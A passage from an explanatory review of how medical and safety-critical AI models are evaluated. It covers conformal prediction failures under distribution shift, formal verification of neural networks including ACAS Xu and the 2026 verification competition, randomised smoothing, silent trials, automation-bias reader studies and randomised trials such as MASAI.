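The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose that 90 of every 100 patients are healthy and 10 are ill. If the sets contain the true answer for 95% of the healthy patients and 45% of the ill ones, overall coverage is:

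*0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%*

The coverage target is met even though the prediction sets miss more than half of the cases of illness. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a dataset of skin images covering seven conditions. They trained five networks and calibrated each ten times on 500 images. Overall coverage was on target, but the sets contained the true answer more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for every other condition, including melanoma.

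They also argue that conformal prediction is of little use when there are only two possible answers. A set can then contain only one answer, both or neither. When the researchers grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets at high coverage included both. The guarantee also doesn't extend to the single-answer sets on their own. A model could reach 90% coverage by giving both answers for 90% of patients, even if its single answers for the other 10% were all wrong. Some published studies have treated single-answer sets as especially accurate. They often are, but only because the network's confidence was already informative.

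### When the new cases differ

Mehrtens and colleagues also trained networks on Camelyon17 images from three hospitals and tested them on images from two others. Coverage fell below the target, and it also failed when they kept the original hospitals and changed only the proportion of images with cancer. Coverage returned to the target after they recalibrated on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals.

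Coverage can fall far below its target when a model is tested on patients from a different hospital. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five kinds of model to detect chronic kidney disease using records of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India. On 61 held-out patients, all five had an AUROC of 1.00, and coverage was between 0.80 and 0.98 against a target of 0.90. On 97 patients from a Boston hospital, coverage was between 0.21 and 0.25, the calibration error was between 0.68 and 0.76, and the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58, close to chance.

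Eniolade warns against reading these figures as an estimate of performance in practice. The Boston records come from a demonstration set of 100 patients, released for workshops and software development. Only 24% of these patients had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% in the Indian data. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for every Boston patient, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from that data.

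The logistic regression results suggest that the model labelled every Boston patient as ill. It gave each patient a set with exactly one answer, and its coverage was 0.237, which matches the share of patients who had the disease (23 of 97). A doctor who saw only the sets would have noticed nothing unusual, since a single answer normally indicates high certainty.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used far more data, taken from a company's supply-chain records, for eight tasks such as predicting the payment terms of an order. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested them on records from after July 2020. Each task had 50 models and at least 35,000 calibration cases, so small samples cannot explain the results. The table shows average coverage against a 90% target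 for five of the tasks.

| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Influence of the top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% | 54% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% | 51% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% | 47% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% | 49% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |

Coverage fell by between 8.5 and 11.3 points on the other three tasks. Across all eight, the same real-world change reduced coverage by between 0.1 and 77.1 points. Standard shift detectors flagged every task, but the size of the shift they measured had almost no relation to the loss of coverage.

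Lee attributes the worst failures to models that depended heavily on one unstable input. The models for shipping conditions and sales group relied mainly on the sales document number, and only about 2% of those numbers appeared in both the training and test records. These models made wrong predictions with high confidence, so their prediction sets shrank while coverage fell sharply. Lee proposes measuring, before release, how much of the total influence on a model's outputs comes from its top input, and treating a share above 40% as a warning. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, this share had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage.

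The rule is less reliable than that correlation suggests. Lee derived the 40% limit from the eight supply-chain tasks, and it wrongly flags the sales office model, which could also use a second, more stable input. The rule also worked mainly for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. For neural networks on the supply-chain tasks, the correlation was only 0.43, so the rule offers little help with medical images.

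### Repairs and what they require

Researchers have proposed several ways to restore coverage in a new setting. Each replaces exchangeability with some other knowledge.

| Method | What it does | What the user needs | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted | Gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones | Enough new inputs to estimate how much more common each kind of case has become | The relation between inputs and answers |
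| Group-wise | Sets a separate threshold for each diagnosis or patient group | Labelled calibration cases from every group | The cases within each group |
| Pseudo-labelled | Calibrates on new inputs, using the model's own answers as labels | New inputs without labels | The frequency of each answer, with only limited change in the inputs |
| Adaptive | Moves the threshold after each hit or miss | The true answer soon after each prediction | Nothing, but the guarantee covers only the long-run average |
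| Recalibrated | Repeats the calibration in the new setting | New labelled cases | The new setting itself |

Weighting suits a hospital whose patients are older than those in the calibration data but otherwise similar. It cannot help if the calibration data contain no comparable patients. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) explain in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that it also fails in general when the same diagnosis looks different in the images, as it might after a change of sensor, because the relation between images and answers may also change.

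Setting a separate threshold for each group addresses the case in which coverage is 90% overall but only 45% for ill patients. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) does this for each diagnosis in a study of Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. The method is difficult to use when a group is rare. At 10% prevalence, a hospital needs about 990 patients to obtain 99 who are ill, and it needs even more if it wants separate thresholds for women or older patients. Raising the threshold for illness also adds "ill" to the prediction sets of more people who are healthy.

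Siahkali and colleagues studied how to recalibrate without new labels. They altered photographs from ten categories and aimed for 80% coverage. At a medium level of alteration, the original threshold gave 52% coverage. Recalibrating with the model's predictions as labels gave 49%, because coverage under that method cannot exceed the model's accuracy. Their improved version replaces the prediction with a random label wherever the model is uncertain, which raises the threshold. It reached 91% coverage, but the prediction sets contained 3.8 of the ten categories on average. Calibrating with the true labels would have given 80% coverage and an average of 2.3 categories per set.

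The basic adaptive method updates the miss rate that it uses for the next case:

*α_next = α_now + γ (α − miss)*

Here *miss* is 1 if the last set left out the true answer and 0 otherwise, and *γ* controls the step size. After a miss, the working *α* falls and the next sets grow. In Lee's study this restored 48 to 72 points of coverage on the three worst tasks, but the sets for sales group grew to 74–89% of the 459 possible answers, too large to be of any use in placing an order. In medicine, the method is feasible if a laboratory result confirms the diagnosis within days, but it would react too slowly for a model that predicts deaths over the next five years.

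Recalibrating on local cases requires the fewest assumptions, but it removes much of the guarantee's appeal, which is that a vendor could ship it with the product. A hospital with 1,000 labelled local images could also use them for validation. Mehrtens and colleagues suggest that this much data might be more useful for training a better model.

### Whether clinicians decide better

Even a trustworthy uncertainty estimate helps patients only if it improves decisions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty.

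The most encouraging evidence concerns hiding doubtful predictions altogether. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) asked 259 clinicians to diagnose and treat hospital patients. Their accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions. When the software withheld those predictions and notified the clinicians, accuracy was 64%. Withholding undid most of the harm, but it didn't make clinicians more accurate than they were without AI. The confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap (56–75% and 46–66%). Similar overall accuracy can also hide a different mix of mistakes, such as more missed diagnoses and fewer false ones.

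Displaying a model's confidence does not always help its users. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 American clinicians read breast ultrasound images with help from a model that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores increased their trust and led them to rely on the model too much, which reduced their accuracy. Low scores made them slower and more cautious. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

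Several studies measured trust, speed or confidence instead of whether decisions were correct. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians who saw where the software was uncertain rated their trust in it at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 without that information, and reviewed each case in 39 seconds instead of 45. These changes are an improvement only if the extra trust was deserved. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' average confidence in their own diagnoses was 7.82 when the software displayed high certainty and 7.69 when it displayed low certainty. The scores differed by 0.07 even when the software's certainty was hidden, so displaying it made very little difference.

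*Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* measured diagnostic performance by AUROC, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Radiologists averaged 83.0 alone, 84.0 with AI assistance, and 84.3 when the AI's opinion counted only in uncertain cases. The AI alone scored 85.9.

*Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a registered trial from the University of California, San Francisco, tests how 95% intervals affect clinicians' decisions. Clinicians see predictions, some accurate and some deliberately misleading, with or without intervals, then revise their diagnosis and choose tests and treatments. The misleading predictions let the researchers measure whether an interval helps clinicians reject a wrong answer, which ratings of trust cannot show.

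## Mathematical proof of a network's behaviour

Formal verification checks a claim about a network for every input in a stated range, including inputs too rare to turn up in any test, whereas all the evidence described so far comes from running a model on a sample of inputs. This is possible because a trained network is a fixed formula, so a claim such as "the output never falls below −0.5 for inputs between 0 and 2" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false.

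A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output lacks the property, until it finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A common property is local robustness. For an X-ray that the network labels "pneumonia", the input set contains every image that differs from it by at most a small amount *ε* in each pixel, and the property is that the label stays the same.

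### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Here is a network with two of them:

*f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2*

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1, so the property *f(x)* ≥ −0.5 holds. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier calculates bounds instead.

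The simplest bounds are intervals. ReLU(*x*) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(*x* − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. An output of −1 would require ReLU(*x*) = 0, which happens only at *x* = 0, and ReLU(*x* − 1) = 1, which happens only at *x* = 2.

Splitting the range at *x* = 1 is enough to prove the property. On the left half, the second unit gives 0, so *f(x)* = *x*, which lies between 0 and 1. On the right half, intervals give bounds of 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. If the verifier keeps the terms in *x* there instead of replacing them with intervals, they cancel, and *f(x)* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1 exactly.

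A verifier can also keep linear terms without splitting, by bounding a unit between two straight lines. For *x* between 0 and 2, ReLU(*x* − 1) lies on or below the line *x*/2, so *f(x)* ≥ *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2 ≥ 0. It also lies on or above the line *x* − 1, so *f(x)* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. Zero is also a valid lower line, but it gives the looser bound *f(x)* ≤ *x* ≤ 2.

| Method | Bounds on *f* |
|---|---|
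| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Intervals, split at *x* = 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Linear terms, split at *x* = 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Best straight lines, no split | 0 to 1 |

Carrying such bounds from layer to layer is called bound propagation. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the units' outputs add up, so the final bounds are often too loose. When the bounds don't settle the problem, branch-and-bound splits it in two and calculates new bounds for each part. A split can divide the input range or fix one unit as "on" (passing its input through) or "off" (giving zero). In the small example, splitting at *x* = 1 does both.

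### Why the exact problem is hard

A network with *n* ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of units being on or off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Within each combination, the network is a simple linear formula. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large family of problems that are equally hard in a precise sense.

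Their proof shows that a verifier could solve any 3-SAT problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "*a* or *b* or *c*", is true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. A single ReLU unit can then evaluate the clause:

*y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))*

For each clause, *y* is 1 if at least one of the three literals is true and 0 otherwise. With *m* clauses, the network adds up the *m* values of *y*, and the verifier searches for an input that makes the sum equal *m*. Such an input exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Extra units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. No known method solves every problem of this kind in a time that grows only as a fixed power of its size, so any exact verifier is likely to time out on some networks.

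Many practical cases are easier than the worst case. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, splits a unit only after repeated attempts to avoid doing so. On networks with 300 units, it went at most 69 splits deep.

### The collision-avoidance networks

Those networks came from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design stored its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern because certified aircraft hardware has limited memory. Engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds) and scores five options: do nothing, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right.

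Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that the advice is never "do nothing" when an intruder is directly ahead, and they proved it for the situations they specified on all 42 networks tested. Another was that "do nothing" is never the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slower. This failed on 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice, so the error was in the specification. Reluplex also found an input on which one network disagreed with the table, and it timed out on a few instances. Some proofs were slow, and one took 50 hours for a single network.

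Researchers have since used these networks as a standard test. In the 2026 verification competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

Each of these properties concerns a single piece of advice, but the system is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether it does. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, which left a finite number of inputs to run through the networks. They then worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether any could start from a safe distance.

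Bak and Tran's program usually took less than a minute to find a case that ended in a collision, and the collisions also happened when they replayed the cases without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. For aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and proved that the rounded system was safe. At 964 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system.

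Random simulation would have found some of these failures but not others. Engineers had previously evaluated the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters, and Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. Each batch averaged about 17 near-collisions when the aircraft flew at the same height, but only 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing.

### The 2026 competition

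*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won, solving 3,164 instances (94%). It combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound. The α stands for a method that adjusts the bounding lines to tighten the bounds, and the β for one that uses each split's assumption that a neuron is on or off when computing them.

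| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 200 categories (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

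The table shows the winner's results on six benchmarks. The overall figure of 94% falls to 91% without the sentence classifiers, which are tiny networks but account for almost a third of all instances. Size alone does not determine difficulty. The winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It left more than a third of the vision transformer instances unsolved, although those networks are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU. They are also the basis of large language models, which can have more than a thousand times as many parameters as VGG16.

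SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives some idea of what branch-and-bound adds. It searches for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole difference.

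The field grew quickly in a year. The previous contest had the same winner but only seven ranked tools and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A new specification format also lets users compare two runs of a network, for instance to require that a higher input never produces a lower output.

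### Rounding errors and unchecked proofs

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. In 2025, some counterexamples violated the property being checked on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one requiring an exact violation and one allowing a tolerance of a millionth. The tools in fifth and sixth place swapped positions between the rankings, and one tool had 55 wrong answers in one ranking and 437 in the other.

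A tolerance in checking counterexamples can make a true statement look false. In the small example, *f(x)* is never below 0, and it equals 0 at *x* = 0. A counterexample to "*f(x)* ≥ 0" needs an output below 0, but a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept any output below 0.0001, including the one at *x* = 0. One tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could then both be scored as correct.

For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required each counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set, and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample invalidates other tools' claims of proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't invalidate those claims.

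This makes the scoring repeatable. However, many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the computer in the aircraft rounds its results. The verifier may also round its own calculations. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error in Reluplex, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. Some tools allow for rounding. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

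Verifiers can also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one, on a benchmark whose designers had planted hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Without planted counterexamples, false proofs are hard to catch, because the competition accepts a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than the overall winner, and received full marks. That benchmark's designers had removed images with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

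### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a weaker guarantee, but it works for a network of any size or design. It builds a new classifier around the network instead of analysing the network itself. The new classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them, and returns the most frequent label. A small change to the image hardly affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the most frequent label if that label won by a wide margin.

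Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large the change can be. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* the probability of the most frequent label, and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than:

*R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]*

Here *Φ⁻¹* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With only two labels, the formula becomes *R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)*.

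The proof for two labels finds the worst case among all networks that give label A to a share *p_A* of the noisy copies of an image. If someone shifts the image by a distance *d*, the network that loses the most A labels is one that divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of A labels falls to *Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)*, which stays above one half exactly when *d* is less than *σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)*. Every other network with the same *p_A* keeps at least as large a share.

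If *σ* = 0.5 and *p_A* = 90%, the radius is about 0.64. A change of that size could alter one pixel by 64% of the full brightness range, or 10,000 pixels by 0.64% each.

The certificate is probabilistic because nobody can calculate *p_A* exactly for a large network. The tester estimates it from a sample and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the rule of three supports only *p_A* ≥ 99.7% with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.37. If 100,000 copies all received the same label, the radius would rise only to about 2.0. With more samples, the tester can make the chance of a wrong certificate as small as they like, but not zero.

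The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is less accurate because it has to classify noisy images. In 2019 results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the version that Cohen and colleagues tuned for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of images correctly and was certifiably right on 49%. For a radius of 3, the figures were 44% and 12%. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), the mathematics behind the usual form of noise supports guarantees only for alterations measured by this one kind of distance, though researchers have extended the method to others.

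### Provable properties and wanted properties

*Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that certified robustness guarantees only that the altered input gets the same prediction as the original. The prediction can still be wrong. A pneumonia model that outputs "no pneumonia" for every X-ray would pass every robustness check. So might a model that relies on signs of which hospital took the X-ray rather than signs of disease, since small pixel changes need not hide the hospital's signs.

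Researchers can partly account for correctness by counting only the test images that a model labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under small changes. Ladner and colleagues list such figures for networks trained specifically to be provable. On photographs in ten categories, one network labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and 66.0% both correctly and provably stably, for changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels in each pixel. Another, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, scored 57.2% and 35.5%. These figures depend on the test set's labels, with all their weaknesses. The proof also extends each correct answer only to near-copies of the same image, so it does not cover a new patient's X-ray.

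Attempts to prove more realistic properties run into a similar problem. One benchmark in the competition covers images from a moving camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted handwritten digits, so the proof covers only digits that network can generate. For the sentence classifiers, each sentence and its rewordings are represented as points in a 30-dimensional space, and the property to prove is that every point in the smallest box around them gets the same label. Most of the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be inputs that no user could type.

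The objection is weaker for control systems because engineers can often write the requirements as inequalities. One benchmark, for a small drone's controller, requires a quantity somewhat like energy to keep falling so that the drone stabilises. α,β-CROWN resolved all 80 instances, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. Another set of 12 instances asks whether a system that starts in a safe region always stays there, for every state within given bounds. The winner resolved all of those too. Properties like these matter in their own right, and aviation certifiers already require similar evidence.

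Such a proof still depends on a model of the physical world. In the drone benchmark, a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion replaces the drone, so the result applies to the real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate. The systems are also small, with six inputs or fewer. A controller that steers by camera has the original difficulty, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a runway. In a benchmark for an aircraft that taxis by camera, a network replaces the camera and generates pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent everything else in the scene.

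The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows both the value and the limits of formal verification. Engineers could state exactly that two aircraft must not come within 500 feet of each other at the same height, and checking this requirement exposed dangerous failures that simulation would often have missed. But researchers spent years proving properties of single pieces of advice, which were easier to check and did not imply that the aircraft would avoid each other. Formal verification is therefore most useful where the requirement concerns a few measured quantities and the physics is well understood. In medicine it can settle narrower questions, such as whether entering a blood sugar reading in different units could ever change a model's decision.

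Proofs are becoming easier to produce. AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs in mathematics. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second in 2026, solving 3,108 instances with no recorded errors. A mathematical conjecture states exactly what to prove, but nobody has written an equivalent statement for "this X-ray shows pneumonia", and a faster prover does not supply one.

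## Silent trials and randomised trials

Mathematical proofs and tests on stored data concern a model's outputs, but patients benefit only if staff act appropriately on those outputs. Doctors may ignore a correct warning from an accurate pneumonia model, or believe a wrong one.

Live data are also messier than stored data. The stored record of a patient admitted on Tuesday may include a blood result that the laboratory returned on Wednesday. A model running on the ward has to produce its score on Tuesday, without that result.

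### A silent trial, step by step

In a silent trial, a hospital runs a model on live patients in its intended setting but hides the output from the staff who treat them. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney from poor urine drainage. Some cases clear up and others need surgery, so the children have repeated ultrasound scans for years and sometimes painful tests. The model was meant to predict which kidneys were obstructed from the scans. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve the blockage.

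They developed the model on 1,643 kidney examinations from 294 children, counting each scan of a kidney separately. From August to December 2020, doctors treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and recorded its predictions. The team later compared the predictions with the surgical decisions. This first silent trial covered 523 examinations of 150 children, and the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

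| Test data | Change to the model or images | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out fifth of the original data | None | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | None | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side of the body added as inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Images saved again as JPEG files | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial | JPEG files, and retraining on all earlier data | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

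The researchers first suspected that differences between the patients explained the model's drop in performance. The new children were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and the proportion of left to right kidneys had changed. Giving the model this information barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNGs, which keep it. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model restored most of its performance. The held-out test could not have revealed the problem, because its images came from the original collection.

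The AUROC of 0.84 is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had used the same patients to find the fix. They therefore ran a second silent trial on 711 examinations of 202 children, and the AUROC was 0.92. They had set the threshold to reach 90% sensitivity. Sensitivity was instead 99%, but about four in five of the flagged kidneys were not obstructed. A higher threshold might suit the clinic better. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists choosing thresholds among the uses of a silent trial.

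Kwong and colleagues also report a sensitivity above 90% in every patient group they could assess. But the second trial included only six examinations of obstructed kidneys in girls. The model flagged all six, which gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval for sensitivity of 61% to 100%.

Hiding the output also keeps it from influencing the reference standard. If surgeons had seen the predictions, they might have operated on more of the children the model flagged, which would have made the model look more accurate.

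### Uneven practice and missing guidance

Few silent trials are this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), published in *Nature Health*, screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that met its criteria. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC and predictive values. Far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical truth at the hospital, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The articles also contained relatively little about how staff would use the model. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

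A silent run can be useful without such a check, but it supports weaker claims. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product silently at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The software can report 124 findings, and hospitals must decide which should move an X-ray up the radiologist's queue. The researchers used 13,802 X-rays from the silent run and 1,282 older ones from patients known to have lung cancer.

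| Findings that trigger priority | Known cancers caught | Share of all X-rays moved up |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 (chosen by a clinical panel) | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

Nobody established which of the 13,802 patients had cancer. The researchers assumed that 1% did, and varying this from 0.5% to 2% hardly changed the estimated specificity. The sensitivity figures have a larger limitation, because a radiologist had already reported an abnormality on all the older X-rays. These X-rays therefore provide no evidence about cancers that radiologists miss.

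McCradden and colleagues set up CANAIRI, an international collaboration, to write the missing guidance. Its members want silent trials to assess more than accuracy, such as how the model fits into the working day, what it costs and whether patients accept it. On Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* page, McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" and argues that it lets hospitals concentrate on the models that pass. The project was still developing its guidance in February 2026, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), and no finished version seems to have appeared since.

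### Reading cases with and without the model

A silent trial cannot show how a model affects decisions, because the people who make them never see its output. Reader studies fill part of this gap by asking clinicians to judge the same cases with and without the model. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists look for bulging arteries on 20 brain scans. The radiologists read each scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart, so they were less likely to remember their first answer. On half the scans, the software had marked at least one bulge that was not there.

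Those false marks were a test of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, takes its clearest estimate of this bias from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The effect may be smaller in practice, because radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often.

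Other studies have found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), readers' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the software was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the software would improve average accuracy if it was right more than about a quarter of the time. Among students, wrong output reduced accuracy by 9.6 points, so the software would have to be right more than about 42% of the time to improve their average accuracy. This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful, which is seldom true.

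A hospital cannot easily predict which of its staff will benefit from AI assistance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The effect of assistance varied widely among them, and neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted it. Giving a good doctor a good model can also help less than expected. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a randomised study of written cases in which access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

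Readers in such studies know that no patient depends on their answers, so they may behave differently at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had received the chatbot's output from notes by doctors who had not.

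### Randomised trials up to 2023

A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or clinics at random to use the model or go without it. The groups are then alike on average, so if their outcomes differ by more than would be expected by chance, the use of the model is the likely cause.

Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 such trials published between 2018 and late 2023. Of these, 70 (81%) had a favourable result on their main measure, but 54 took place at a single centre, and the median trial had only 359 patients. Gastroenterology had the most trials, 37, and four groups ran 24 of them. More than half of the 86 trials mainly assessed how well clinicians detected or measured something, such as the share of patients in whom they found a growth, rather than whether patients became healthier.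 Han and colleagues also think some unsuccessful trials probably went unpublished.

Most products still have no such evidence. The FDA had cleared 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, and researchers could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay (2026).

### Breast screening in Sweden

The results of larger trials since then have been more mixed. The most encouraging of these trials is MASAI, which randomised 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists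 detect cancers.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance, here 20%. The upper end of the interval is just inside that margin.

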